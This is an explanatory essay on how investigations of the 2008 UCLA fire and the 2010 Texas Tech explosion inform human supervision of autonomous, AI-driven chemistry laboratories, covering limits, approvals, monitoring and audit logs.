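# What laboratory accident records teach about human supervision of autonomous experiments

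## How laboratory work is supervised, and what an autonomous experiment changes

Laboratory supervision is what people other than the experimenter do to keep an experiment safe. They set its limits, approve the plan, watch the work and, if they have the power, stop it. In a university chemistry laboratory, the experimenter is usually a graduate student, supervised by a professor, older students and a few university offices. An autonomous laboratory, also called a self-driving laboratory, replaces the student with software that chooses the experiments and machines that run them with little human handling.

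Investigators have reconstructed some serious accidents in conventional laboratories in enough detail to establish what the supervisor knew, which warnings people saw and who could have stopped the work. People deciding how to oversee an autonomous laboratory can learn from these reconstructions, but they should be careful when using them as evidence.

### Who supervises a university experiment

The principal investigator (PI) is the professor or senior scientist who runs a research group and answers for its work. The U.S. workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), lists many duties for PIs in the advisory guidance in its *Occupational Exposure to Hazardous Chemicals in Laboratories (Non-Mandatory Appendix); Technical Amendment* (2013), including reviewing procedures for safety problems before assigning them to others and keeping untrained people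 away from hazardous chemicals. But a PI cannot watch every experiment. Most groups meet about once a week, and a PI may see a student's data at the meeting without learning how much material the student used to get it.

Senior students and postdoctoral researchers fill some of that gap. They teach newcomers the techniques, and they are near enough to notice a colleague working without goggles. But they have little authority and some reason to keep quiet. *Safe Science* (2014), a National Research Council study of safety in academic chemistry, describes how students' dependence on the PI for both their income and their degree can discourage them from reporting hazards and shortcuts. Students also feel pressure to produce results, which one summed up as "time is thesis".

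The safety office is the institution's environmental health and safety staff, who train, inspect and advise laboratories. Inspectors can see an unlabelled bottle or a blocked exit on the day of the visit, but not a reaction planned for the following week. The National Research Council found that at many institutions the safety officer has more laboratories to cover than one person can manage, and that these laboratories do very different kinds of work. Under OSHA's guidance, the department chair raises any violations with the PI. The chair often runs a research group too, and so has to police peers. PIs may regard inspections as an intrusion on academic freedom. An inspector who can only make recommendations lacks stop authority, the power to halt work without first persuading the person who runs it.

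The funder is furthest from the bench. It sees proposals and progress reports, and it can end a grant. *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, a 2011 case study by the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, counted nineteen federal agencies that paid for academic research. Not all of them attached safety conditions to the money.

### The working vocabulary

A hazard evaluation is an organised search, before work starts, for the ways an experiment could cause harm. For example, a chemist about to distil an old bottle of ether first checks whether explosive peroxides have formed in it. OSHA's guidance suggests five questions, starting with what the hazards are and what the worst outcome could be, and ending with what to do if something goes wrong. Industry has had far more elaborate methods for decades. The CSB looked for an equivalent suited to research laboratories and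 found none, so the American Chemical Society produced *Identifying and Evaluating Hazards in Research Laboratories* (2015). It offers five methods, from simple checklists to "what-if" analysis, in which researchers ask what would happen if each part of a plan went wrong.

A standard operating procedure is a set of written instructions for a task, including its limits and precautions. A sheet beside a furnace, for example, might give the maximum temperature and the order in which to open the gas valves. Management of change is the rule that someone reviews a change to a process for new hazards before anyone makes it. A student who wants to switch to a solvent with a lower boiling point has the change checked first. The rule is hard to apply in research, where people change something nearly every day, so a laboratory has to decide which changes need review. OSHA's guidance singles out making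 a larger batch. One reason is that a flask with every dimension doubled holds eight times as much reacting liquid but has only four times the surface through which heat can escape.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a flask cracking and spilling solvent beside a hotplate that happens to be off. The National Research Council classifies near misses as leading indicators, measures that, unlike injury counts, can reveal a hazard before anyone gets hurt.

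The hierarchy of controls ranks protections from the most reliable, removing the hazard, to the least reliable, protective equipment. For example, replacing a toxic solvent with a harmless one is better than using a fume hood, which is better than a rule limiting working time, which is better than gloves. The CSB explains this order by noting that a control is less reliable if it needs a person to act. By that logic, human supervision belongs in the lower half, because it works only when the supervisor is paying attention and knows what to look for.

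### Why investigators look past the last person to act

In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) distinguished two approaches to explaining accidents. The more obvious is the person approach, which traces accidents to forgetfulness, inattention and similar lapses in the people who do the hands-on work, such as those at the laboratory bench. The system approach focuses on the conditions those people work in.

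Reason illustrated the system approach with the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each layer of protection is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Suppose a student heats a flammable solvent on an open bench and it catches fire. The student made the last mistake, but the written procedure may not have mentioned a fume hood, the inspector may have come on a day when nobody was heating anything, and the PI may not have known that the student was using that solvent. Reason called mistakes like the student's active failures, and the older gaps, which can go unnoticed for years, latent failures.

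The CSB adopted the model because correcting a weakness higher up can prevent many similar accidents, whereas correcting the immediate cause prevents only an identical one.

The Swiss cheese model is a simplification. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) traces its development over about ten years and reviews its origins and critics. The CSB noted that its own version leaves out how much each hole matters and how reliable each layer is. The drawing also makes the layers look independent, but they often aren't, and adding layers does little good when they share a weakness. For example, if three independent checks each miss one dangerous plan in ten, only one such plan in a thousand gets past all three. That figure could be close to one in ten if all three checks depend on the same busy professor.

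### Once round a closed loop

In a closed-loop experiment, software uses each result to choose the next trial, which machines then run. A campaign is a series of these trials in pursuit of one goal. A laboratory can be automated without running closed-loop experiments. *What is missing in autonomous discovery* (Maffettone, Friederich and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes self-driving laboratories from high-throughput ones, where machines generate data quickly but human experts have often designed all the experiments.

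Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, describe one loop in detail, from a laboratory in Toronto. They wanted to know which of six oxidant systems, at which of four doses, made the most of a particular dye. People mixed the 24 reactions and four controls by hand in the wells of a plastic plate. An AI agent, a language model with access to software tools, then decided which well to measure next on an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass. The loop ran like this:

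1. The researcher states the goal, and the agent drafts operating limits, the written bounds within which a system may act without asking. In Toronto these covered the measurement method, the sample volume, the permitted wells and the number of measurements. The researcher approves the limits and, with a separate switch, allows the agent to act.
2. The agent reads the results so far and proposes a trial.
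3. Conventional software that the agent cannot bypass checks the request. The well must be on the list and not already in the queue, the method must be the approved one, and the instrument must be free. A request that fails goes back with an error message.
4. The machine runs the trial.
5. A background program detects the finished measurement and wakes the agent, which interprets the data and flags any sample that seems to have failed.
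6. The agent picks another well, repeats a doubtful one or ends the campaign.

The agent made 465 tool calls, and the checks refused or deferred twelve requests. One came before the researcher had switched the agent on. The others were scheduling conflicts, such as a well already in the queue or an instrument in use. The checks could not have refused a request because of chemical danger since, as Liu and colleagues point out, they govern which actions reach the instrument and do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous.

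The chemicals were already mixed, so a poor choice by the Toronto agent mostly wasted instrument time. The risks are greater when software also decides what to mix or heat. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a false sentence is undesirable, but a wrong command to a physical laboratory can damage equipment or create a safety hazard. *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, by Canty, Bennett and colleagues, observes that the term "closed loop" often leaves out restocking and maintenance, so people may still come in to handle the chemicals and machines.

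### Four places where a person can supervise

A student running an experiment at the bench also does some of the supervising. The student can smell a leak or see a mixture darken, and wants to avoid getting burned. Software has only the measurements that its builders thought to supply. Once software chooses the experiments, people have to apply their judgement at four other points: setting the limits, approving trials, watching runs and auditing them afterwards.

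Setting limits takes the least of a supervisor's attention, because a limit still applies while the person who set it is asleep. But it works only if it is hard to change. About twenty minutes after approving the Toronto campaign, the researcher decided to have every well measured and raised the maximum from 20 measurements to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new maximum was entered directly in the campaign record, bypassing the approval step. The change did no harm, but it was the kind that management of change is meant to catch, and the software had no step for reviewing it.

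Approving trials one at a time is like having a careful student ask the PI before going ahead. This is called escalation, which means taking a decision to someone with more knowledge or authority before going on. Liu and colleagues deliberately did not require it inside the approved limits, because a loop that waits for approval can run no faster than the person approving. A simulation can do part of the approving instead. The system in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) rehearses each run in a digital copy of the laboratory and rejects plans that would make a robot collide with something or bring incompatible chemicals together. This check catches the dangers that someone has written into it. A chemist reading the same plan might spot a different danger, but might also miss every danger after reading two hundred plans in a week.

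Watching a run means being able to see trouble and act on it in time. In Toronto the longest stretch without a message from the researcher was 8 hours 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. The emergency stop blocks new submissions but lets a measurement already under way finish, and nobody used it during the campaign. Some faults need physical intervention more than a stop button. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026), people steered a robot arm remotely, by camera, to finish an interrupted transfer, replace a missing rack and pick up a dropped vial. This keeps the operator away from the hazard, but somebody still has to notice the fault.

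Auditing comes too late to help the run being audited, but it may help the next one. A good record lets the auditor distinguish failures that look alike from outside. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an event log that separates bad proposals by the software, actions blocked by a safety check, and device malfunctions, each of which needs a different repair. The design has not yet undergone systematic safety testing on real hardware. The Toronto system already records every tool call in order, in a history the agent cannot alter, but it does not yet have a single log that also covers how people prepared the samples and when they intervened.

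### What an accident report can establish

A good investigation can usually establish the order of events, the rules in force, who knew about the work and who had the authority to stop it. The CSB uses documents, interviews and site inspections, and it charts the decisions of everyone who might have prevented the accident, up to regulators and funders. It cannot punish anyone, and US law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which may make witnesses more willing to talk.

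Gaps in the original records limit what investigators can establish. At Texas Tech, the laboratory notebooks had no dates and did not always give quantities, and nobody had weighed the material that exploded, so the CSB had to rely mainly on interviews. Investigators and the people they interview also know the outcome, so a remark that nobody noticed at the time can look like an obvious warning in hindsight. Similarly, an investigator who follows the system approach and searches every level of an organisation for weaknesses will probably find some, whether or not they made the accident more likely.

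The hardest limitation to overcome is that investigators study only accidents. Suppose nine out of ten laboratories that had explosions had no written limit on quantities. If nine out of ten laboratories without explosions also had none, the missing limit does not help to tell the two groups apart. Nobody writes an official report when a PI's question leads a student to make a smaller batch, and the United States had no national system for reporting university accidents or near misses when the CSB wrote its report. A single report can therefore prove that a certain failure of supervision is possible, and often show how it happened, but not how common it is or how often the same arrangements worked. Autonomous laboratories could keep better records of this, because their software can log the requests it refuses as well as those it allows. The twelve refusals in Toronto are a small record of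 checks that worked, which conventional laboratories seldom keep.

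## UCLA, 2008: a fatal fire, an uncorrected inspection and a prosecution

Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research associate, worked in a chemistry laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). On 29 December 2008, a plastic syringe came apart while she was using it, and the liquid inside caught fire. She died of her burns 18 days later. Prosecutors eventually charged the university and her principal investigator, Patrick Harran. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), this was probably the first US criminal case over an accident in an academic laboratory.

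Most of the detail comes from two accounts. *Learning From UCLA* (Kemsley, 2009), an article in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*, reconstructs the fire from public records. *Investigation Report* (Baudendistel, 2009) also draws on sworn interviews with Harran and several members of his group. Baudendistel worked for California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, and was looking for evidence of a crime. No court ever tested the report's conclusions, but its most damaging testimony comes from Harran's own researchers and UCLA's safety staff.

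### The transfer on 29 December

The liquid was tert-butyllithium, which is pyrophoric, meaning it ignites on contact with air. Sangji needed it for the first step of a synthesis she had run once before, in October, with about 54 millilitres. This time she wanted three times as much product, so she needed 159.5 millilitres. She was drawing it from the supplier's bottle about 53 millilitres at a time, with a 60-millilitre syringe.

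The supplier, Sigma-Aldrich, publishes a bulletin on handling such chemicals. In its procedure, the chemist clamps the bottle upright and inserts a needle one to two feet long, which is long enough to reach the liquid without tipping the bottle. Gentle nitrogen pressure then fills the syringe, so the chemist does not have to pull the plunger. For more than 50 millilitres, Sigma-Aldrich recommends a cannula, a double-ended needle that carries the liquid from one sealed vessel to another.

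Sangji's needle was about two inches long, too short to reach the liquid in an upright bottle. She had to tip the bottle or lay it on its side, steady it with one hand and pull the plunger with the other. With 53 millilitres in the 60-millilitre syringe, the plunger was nearly all the way out. She told fire investigators in the emergency room that she had pulled it out too far.

Kemsley lists other possible contributing factors: moisture or air could have made the plunger stick, or Sangji may have forgotten to turn on the gas supply to the bottle. Nobody can now tell, because nobody recorded the state of the fume hood before officials asked Harran to make the experiment safe. Accounts also differ on the role of hexane, a flammable solvent. Sangji said that some had spilled on her clothes and burned, and Kemsley's account includes an open flask of it. Baudendistel found no open container near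 the hood and noted that her experiment did not call for hexane. After the fire, Harran had two researchers remove solvent drums from the room. He said that the drums had nothing to do with the accident but "it just looked bad", the Los Angeles Times reported in *UCLA lab fire probe criticized*. University police concluded that no crime had occurred.

Sangji was wearing nitrile gloves and a synthetic sweatshirt, but no lab coat. Most of the group was away for the winter break. Wei Feng Chen, a postdoctoral researcher, was working in the same room but had never used tert-butyllithium. A second postdoc, Hui Ding, was next door, and Harran was in his office one floor up. Sangji ran towards the exit, away from the emergency shower. Chen tried to smother the flames with his own lab coat, which caught fire, and then poured water over her from a sink. The burns covered about 43% of her body.

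### What Sangji had been taught, and by whom

UCLA gave new graduate students a two-hour safety session. Sangji, a staff member who arrived mid-term on 13 October, never attended one. The director of the safety office told Kemsley that Sangji would have been expected at the next session, in January. Harran told Baudendistel he understood that the university did not offer the session to staff in her category. UCLA had no written record of any safety training for her.

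Harran watched her carry out a reaction on her first day. It involved moving a chemical under inert gas, but the quantity was tiny and the chemical was not pyrophoric. He considered the technique essentially the same as the one tert-butyllithium requires. He also told her to work with someone experienced before trying anything new, and he assumed that Paul Hurley, the senior postdoc, would show her how to transfer tert-butyllithium. He never asked Hurley whether that had happened, and he never discussed the chemical's dangers with her himself.

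On 16 October Sangji emailed Hurley to ask for his protocol, and she ran the reaction the next day. Two colleagues remembered Hurley helping her with it. Hurley thought he probably had, but could not recall what he told her or whether he gave her anything in writing. Hurley, who had most likely taught her, left UCLA in November, before she tripled the scale.

Hurley's own habits came from watching and listening to other researchers. He doubted that he had ever read the supplier's bulletin properly. His description of how he worked resembles what Sangji did much more closely than the supplier's advice does:

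| | Supplier's advice | Hurley's habit | Sangji, 29 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syringe size | Twice the volume of the draw | About the volume of the draw | 60 ml for about 53 ml |
| Bottle | Clamp it | Usually held it | Apparently held or tipped it |
| Plunger | Let nitrogen push it back | Pulled it | Pulled it |
| Further draws | Change the syringe | Reused the same one | Apparently reused the same one |

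Harran at first told safety staff that his laboratory followed the bulletin. He later described it to Baudendistel as general guidance and said that researchers in his field passed such techniques down as "lore". The group had no standard operating procedure for tert-butyllithium, so it had no written limit on how much to draw with a syringe.

The lore also left out some useful failures. Hurley said that he had pulled the plunger out of a syringe a few times and spilled the contents, though probably never with a pyrophoric chemical. These were near misses of the same kind as the accident that killed Sangji. If the group had discussed them, someone might have suggested a bigger syringe.

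### The inspection in October

Michael Wheatley, the safety officer for chemistry, inspected Harran's temporary laboratories on 30 October, two months before the fire. It was one of his first inspections at UCLA, where he covered about 250 laboratories. Andrew Roberts, a graduate student, showed him round. None of the three people Wheatley saw, including Roberts, wore a lab coat. He also found too much flammable solvent outside the storage cabinets.

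Wheatley asked Roberts to tell the others about the coats, and sent Harran a written report on 5 November. Such reports normally also went to the head of the department and to Wheatley's manager, William Peck. Sangji's time card shows that she was at work on the day of the inspection, but Wheatley did not think he had spoken directly to anyone except Roberts.

By unwritten custom, a PI had 30 days to correct problems found in an inspection. Counted from the report, that period ended on 5 December. On 12 November Harran wrote that the laboratories were "overcrowded and disorganized" and asked to wait until the group moved to its permanent space. Kemsley describes this as a request to postpone a meeting about the report, but Wheatley told Baudendistel that Harran wanted more time to fix the problems. Wheatley agreed without setting a new date, and the group did not move until January.

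The group had corrected some of the problems by the day of the fire. Wheatley had dealt with a few on the spot, and Roberts said he and Hurley had fixed most of the others. But photographs taken after the fire showed about 14 gallons of flammable liquids in a hood, and researchers were still working without lab coats. Roberts believed coats were optional because, he said, Wheatley had told him so. Wheatley's report said people "must" wear them, but Wheatley could not remember whether he had called them discretionary in conversation, and he conceded that UCLA's policy only recommended them. Harran doubted that the finding was accurate but did not contact Wheatley to ask.

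Missing protective equipment was a problem at UCLA long before Harran's laboratory existed. Peck listed it among the most common violations in a newsletter in 2000, and found the same problems when he looked again in 2004. He said his office had no power to enforce its findings. In November 2007, a student without a lab coat spilled burning alcohol on himself and spent about a week in hospital. A week before Sangji's fire, an explosion in another laboratory in her building burned and cut a student who was also working without a coat.

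Sangji might have lived if Harran had met the deadline, but an ordinary lab coat might not have been enough. Mark Potyen, a Sigma-Aldrich chemist, told Baudendistel that a fire-resistant coat was the bare minimum for this work. The inspection also had little chance of finding the more basic problem. Wheatley's checklist covered whether people were wearing coats, but he had never reviewed a laboratory's procedures for handling a chemical, so a laboratory could have passed while using the wrong syringe.

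### Did an experienced hire need closer supervision?

Harran and UCLA maintained that Sangji was an experienced chemist. She had a chemistry degree, had done research at Pomona College for three summers and had worked for several months at a drug company, Norac Pharma. Norac's president, Daniel Levin, agreed that she had more research experience than most people with a bachelor's degree. She had handled air-sensitive chemicals in front of Harran and had already run this reaction once, with a good yield. She also asked for help when she needed a protocol. Ding thought the reaction was complicated for someone at her level, but not difficult if she followed the instructions.

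None of her earlier work, however, had involved pyrophoric chemicals. Harran told fire marshals that he thought she had done the procedure three times before, but her notebook shows only the October run. Norac had also supervised her far more closely than UCLA did. At Norac, she watched her supervisor do any new procedure before doing it herself with the supervisor present, and she never worked in the laboratory without more experienced chemists there. Levin told Baudendistel that, given her experience, she should have been supervised during this transfer. Sigma-Aldrich lets people with only a bachelor's degree do such work, but trains each of them under supervision until they can do it well.

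The case for closer supervision is stronger. Sangji did have general experience, but that was weak evidence that she could carry out one particular dangerous step. Somebody could have checked by watching her do it.

But a supervisor at Sangji's side would have helped only if that supervisor knew when a syringe was too small or had a written limit to consult. Hurley, the obvious candidate, would probably have seen nothing wrong, and Harran might not have stopped her either. A fire marshal recalled that on the day after the fire Harran demonstrated the technique with a needle about as short as Sangji's. A year later Harran said Sangji should have used a needle of six or eight inches, and that drawing 50 millilitres into a 60-millilitre syringe was "pushing it".

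Harran also had a chance to ask on the morning of the fire, when, according to Discover's *Death in the Lab*, he outlined the procedure to Sangji. He told Baudendistel that he had not instructed her to run the reaction, but knew that she was preparing it and planned to make more than before. He did not know how much more. He later called the scale appropriate, so the amount might not have worried him. But asking how she planned to transfer that much could have led them to choose the cannula, which he said he would have preferred.

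### The case against the university and Harran

In May 2009 Cal/OSHA cited UCLA for four violations: keeping no training records, failing to train employees in chemical safety, failing to correct hazards promptly and failing to require suitable clothing. The university paid a fine of $31,875. Cal/OSHA had investigated because Sangji was an employee. Kemsley's account suggests that the agency would not have investigated if she had been a graduate student doing the same experiment.

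Baudendistel's report, which followed in December, concluded that Harran had knowingly exposed Sangji to a serious and foreseeable risk. It recommended charging both him and UCLA with involuntary manslaughter and labour code felonies, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Tragic lab accident kills young worker* (2012). The Los Angeles County District Attorney filed charges two years later, on 27 December 2011, but did not include manslaughter. Prosecutors charged the Regents, the university's governing board, with three felony counts of wilfully violating safety standards and causing an employee's death. Harran faced four felony counts and up to four and a half years in prison, according to Chemistry World's *Out-of-court agreement resolves ongoing lab safety case*.

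The Regents settled with the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office in July 2012. In the *Prosecution Enforcement Agreement*, they accepted responsibility for the conditions in the laboratory on the day of the fire. They also promised to endow a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name, pay up to $50,000 for extra state inspections and follow a detailed set of safety rules for four years. A breach could cost them up to another $500,000. In return, prosecutors dropped the charges. One reason they gave was that after a conviction, the whole university could lose funding and be shut out of important research.

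Harran made a separate agreement on 20 June 2014. He told the court that he was "ultimately responsible for the safety of personnel" in his laboratory, but did not plead guilty. He had to pay $10,000 to the burn centre that treated Sangji, do 800 hours of community service in UCLA's hospital system, teach a summer chemistry course for five years and speak to new students about safety. Sangji's family called the deal little more than "a slap on the wrist". In September 2018 a judge dismissed the case nine months early because Harran had met the conditions. The prosecutors objected, and Sangji's sister told the Los Angeles Times that nobody had warned the family that this could happen.

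The University of California spent about $4.5 million, roughly 140 times the original fine, on private law firms in Harran's defence, as Grant reported in *UC Spent Millions on Lab Death Case*. Neither defendant went to trial, so no court ruled on how closely a PI must supervise an experiment that someone else has planned, let alone one that software has chosen.

### What the University of California changed

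Within months, UCLA began to offer general safety training every month instead of every quarter, withheld laboratory keys from researchers until they had completed it, and bought flame-resistant coats. The Regents' agreement with the District Attorney's Office set stricter rules for chemistry and biochemistry departments across the University of California's campuses. New PIs had to complete safety training before running a laboratory. For listed hazardous chemicals, the most experienced people had to write the procedure, and the PI and everyone who used it had to sign it. Anyone who wanted to increase the scale beyond what the procedure covered needed a new review and the PI's approval, a requirement known as management of change. It would have applied to Sangji's decision to triple the reaction.

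At UCLA, the safety office was required to order an immediate halt to any activity that could imminently cause serious injury, and nobody could work alone with pyrophoric liquids. The ban on working alone might not have changed much on 29 December, since Chen was already in the room and knew nothing about tert-butyllithium. The requirement for a reviewed procedure looks more useful, because the reviewers would have had to consider the supplier's recommendations, including those on needles and syringes.

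There is less evidence about results. In a statement on Harran's 2014 agreement, UCLA pointed to more inspections, stricter rules on protective equipment, a hazard assessment that laboratories must update at least once a year, and a Center for Laboratory Safety founded in 2011. None of these shows whether fewer people got hurt. Commentators disagreed about the prosecution's effect. Russ Phifer of the National Registry of Certified Chemists told Chemistry World that the case had done more for laboratory safety than anything else in 20 years. Paul Bracher, a chemist at Saint Louis University, expected Harran's deal to do slight harm by suggesting that the government was not serious about enforcing labour law in universities.

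In September 2009, nine months after the fatal fire, Baudendistel went to interview the student who had caught fire in 2007 and found him working at a laboratory bench without a lab coat. This shows that the first round of changes had barely reached some laboratories. It doesn't show whether the later rules worked, because the Regents' agreement was still almost three years away.

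## Texas Tech, 2010: an unwritten limit and a hundredfold scale-up

On 7 January 2010, just over a year after the UCLA fire, an explosive compound detonated in front of a graduate student at Texas Tech University in Lubbock. He lost three fingers, and the blast burned his hands and face and perforated one of his eyes. His professors had set a limit of 100 milligrams on how much of such a compound anyone could make. He and another student had made about 10 grams, a hundred times as much, without asking the professors.

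The main account is the CSB's October 2011 case study, published after its first investigation of an academic laboratory. *Texas Tech Lessons* (Kemsley, 2010) adds details from the records of the university's police and safety office. The two accounts agree on most points but differ on whether the students knew about the limit.

### The batch and the explosion

The students worked on ALERT, a research programme on detecting explosives, led by Northeastern University and funded by the U.S. Department of Homeland Security. At Texas Tech, researchers made and tested small samples of explosives that might pose a future threat. Brandon Weeks, a chemical engineer, led the work with Louisa Hope-Weeks, a chemist, in whose laboratory the accident happened.

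The injured student was a fifth-year graduate student but had worked with explosives for only about a year. Nobody had formally trained him to handle them, so he prepared by reading about similar compounds. By the winter of 2009 he was teaching a first-year student to take over the project.

In December the two began making a new compound in batches of 50 to 300 milligrams. Then they made the large batch, which nobody weighed but which is estimated at 10 grams. The first-year student took half for solubility tests. The senior student found lumps in the other half, wetted it with solvent in a mortar and gently pressed the lumps with a pestle. He was working at an open bench without a blast shield. When he thought he had finished, he took off his goggles and walked away. He came back without them to stir the compound once more, and it detonated.

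Texas Tech University's *The Accident*, a short web page, describes a student who used more material than was prudent and worked outside a hood, without a blast shield or protective gear. Its focus on the student's choices is an example of what Reason called the person approach. But Taylor Eighmy, the vice president for research, told Kemsley that the laboratory did not own a blast shield. Students decided for themselves when to wear goggles, and some relied on ordinary glasses. The CSB found that the PIs made similar choices.

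The student seems to have been careless. Colleagues told the safety office that his workspace was disorganised and his containers unlabelled. One said he carried several grams of explosive at a time between buildings in glass vials, in a backpack or coat pocket, even after someone told him that metal would be safer. But his colleagues had noticed these habits before the explosion, so a supervisor who spent more time in the laboratory could have noticed them too.

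### A limit passed on by word of mouth

According to the CSB, the PIs told some students about the 100-milligram limit and assumed that senior students would tell newcomers. The PIs did not write the limit down or check that anyone had understood it. None of the students the CSB interviewed knew of a strict limit. They believed they should make "very small amounts", which they took to mean 200 to 300 milligrams.

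Kemsley reports instead that Hope-Weeks had told the two students to make no more than 100 milligrams. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's press release, *CSB Releases Investigation into 2010 Texas Tech Laboratory Accident* (2011), is slightly softer than the case study, saying that "few" of the students believed there was a strict limit.

These versions could all be partly true. One student may hear "no more than 100 milligrams" as a rule and another as a rough guide. After a serious accident, students also have a reason to remember the instruction as vague, while professors have a reason to remember it as clear. A signed copy of the limit would have settled what the students were told.

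A written limit would also have done some good before the accident. Batches of up to three times the limit had become normal without Hope-Weeks knowing. She told investigators that she had assumed students were making 50 to 100 milligrams and that she never checked. The first-year student was in an especially weak position because newcomers were supposed to learn the limit from senior students, and the senior student doing the teaching was exceeding it. A newcomer who has read the limit can at least ask why a batch is so large.

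### Why the students wanted ten grams

The students wanted good data, and they made a larger batch partly to have enough of the compound for every test. According to the CSB, one heating test takes about 2 milligrams, another takes about 20 in practice, and a hammer test for sensitivity to impact takes roughly 15 to 20 per drop. The hammer test needs several drops from different heights. After the heating tests, a 100-milligram batch would run out in four or five drops, leaving none for the solubility tests.

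They made one large batch because they worried that several small ones would differ from one another. With several batches, nobody could be sure whether a surprising test result came from the compound or from the batch.

Weeks disagreed, telling police that there was "no logical reason" to use 10 grams. According to the police report, 50 to 100 milligrams is normally enough for a full set of tests. Even if the students needed several times that, 10 grams was far too much. But the disagreement suggests that they and the PIs had never worked out together how much the tests required. People will be tempted to exceed a limit that makes their assigned work difficult, so a supervisor who sets one should find out whether the work can be done within it.

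The students had found that small samples wet with water or hexane did not ignite or explode when struck. They assumed that wetting would make the larger batch safe too, and nobody did a hazard evaluation to check.

Their assumption had two weaknesses. First, the larger batch may not have been quite the same material. Keith Butler, chief chemist at the ammunition manufacturer American Ordnance, told Kemsley that the lumps might have contained impurities that appear in a batch of 5 or 10 grams but not in one of 100 milligrams. They might also have been a more dangerous crystal form. Second, a larger amount does more damage when it explodes. U.S. Navy guidelines treat 500 milligrams as enough to injure someone, though not permanently, and the mortar held about ten times that amount. Striking a tiny wet sample can help show whether the material will explode, but not how badly 5 grams could injure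 someone.

The students may have reached 10 grams gradually. A colleague told the safety office that the senior student had begun increasing his batches in June 2009, first to between 1 and 3 grams and then to 5. The CSB describes only small batches before the large one, possibly because it was following a single compound. If the colleague was right, the student had been making larger batches for about six months without incident, which could have reassured him. Charles Wight, a chemist at the University of Utah, thought the students "got complacent because they didn't have any accidents".

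### Leaving the student to decide when to ask

Texas Tech had no rule requiring students to consult a PI before increasing a batch's size or changing its temperature. The PIs relied on students to ask for advice when they needed it. The CSB points out that this works only if students can tell when they need more experienced help, and inexperienced students may misjudge that. The two students thought wetting the compound controlled the danger, so they saw no reason to ask.

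A fixed threshold for escalation, such as having to ask before making more than 100 milligrams, depends less on the student's judgement because following it takes only a balance and an honest record. For explosives work, the U.S. Department of Energy requires contractors to apply in writing for any exemption from a mandatory safety rule. The application must include a plan for any risks the change would create, and an experienced engineer reviews it. The reviewer does not have to be a busy professor. James Stine, who had led an explosives group at Los Alamos National Laboratory, told Kemsley that a worker there would write up a proposed reaction and another approved worker would review it.

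The colleague who knew about the larger batches told the senior student that they were inappropriate, and he replied that things were "just fine". The colleague apparently did not tell either PI. Another complaint did reach a PI, Weeks, who told police that a student had reported the senior student for skipping necessary tests to save time. It is unclear whether the student complained before the explosion. A university working group later recommended appointing an ombudsperson with the authority to ask questions and change procedures, because people who raise safety concerns put themselves at risk (Young, 2010, *Report of the Working Group on Laboratory Safety*).

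The weekly group meeting was one of two regular opportunities for the PIs to find out about the scale-up without waiting for anyone to ask or complain. The CSB found that these meetings dealt mainly with experimental results, not with how students got them or whether the work was safe. A PI could therefore correct mistakes in the analysis every week without knowing how much explosive was in the lab.

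The laboratory notebooks were the other opportunity to catch the scale-up, but the PIs did not review them consistently, and students disagreed about what belonged in them. Some recorded only new discoveries. The senior student had filled 14 pages in the four months before the accident, and some of those were notes from seminars. One undated entry mentions 10 grams. A PI who read the notebook every week might have seen it in time, depending on when the student wrote it. The first-year student kept a typed summary without dates.

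Most PIs don't have time to review everything their research group does, but asking for the largest amount made that week would take less than a minute. One of the PIs had already found a dangerous batch by asking about its size.

### Two earlier incidents

About three years before the explosion, a student in the same research groups accidentally made 30 grams of a known explosive by using the wrong units. When the student described the work at a group meeting, the PI asked how much there was and, after hearing the answer, immediately divided the explosive into smaller, less hazardous quantities. The student who lost three fingers in 2010 was already in the laboratory and saw this happen.

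Nobody reported the near miss outside the two groups. The CSB thought that a written procedure on the dangers of scaling up, explained to each new student, might have made the 2010 accident less likely. Its investigators later listed questions that somebody should have asked after the near miss, including how long the 30 grams had existed before the meeting, whether the student had felt comfortable admitting the mistake, and whether luck or some precaution had prevented an explosion.

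Nobody recorded what the senior student learned from this near miss. The PI's reaction should have been a strong warning to everyone who saw it, but people can learn the wrong lesson from a near miss. The student may have remembered that the PI was alarmed, or that 30 grams had not exploded. He may also have seen it as a mistake with units that had little to do with deliberately making more. A discussion of why large amounts are dangerous would have covered both the mistake and a deliberate scale-up.

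In the other incident, at about the same time, a reaction began giving off gas with loud bangs. The student running it took it out of its ice bath on another student's advice. This made the banging worse, and she fled. The fire department came and the building was cleared. The groups concluded that a student should stay nearby to tell the emergency services what is in the flask, which was reasonable advice but applied only after something had gone wrong. The CSB noticed that the student had asked another student for help, just as the two students in 2010 relied on each other, and that no rule had prompted her to ask a PI.

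Some members of the groups first heard of these incidents after the 2010 explosion. Graduate students leave every few years, so a group that keeps no record of its near misses will gradually forget them.

### Why inspecting 118 laboratories changed little

The chemistry department had 118 laboratories. A departmental safety adviser and an inspector from the safety office checked them. They frequently found violations and reported them to the PI and the department chair, but often nobody corrected the problems.

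The CSB traced this largely to the university's chain of command. The safety office had no authority to shut down a laboratory and saw itself as a "consultant". It belonged to the facilities department and reported to the vice president for administration and finance. The people with power over professors were the chair, dean and provost, who managed them, and the vice president for research, who controlled the university's internal research funds. The safety office did not have to send its findings to either the provost or the vice president for research. Some PIs regarded reports to the chair as "building a case" against them, and said they could not "babysit" their students.

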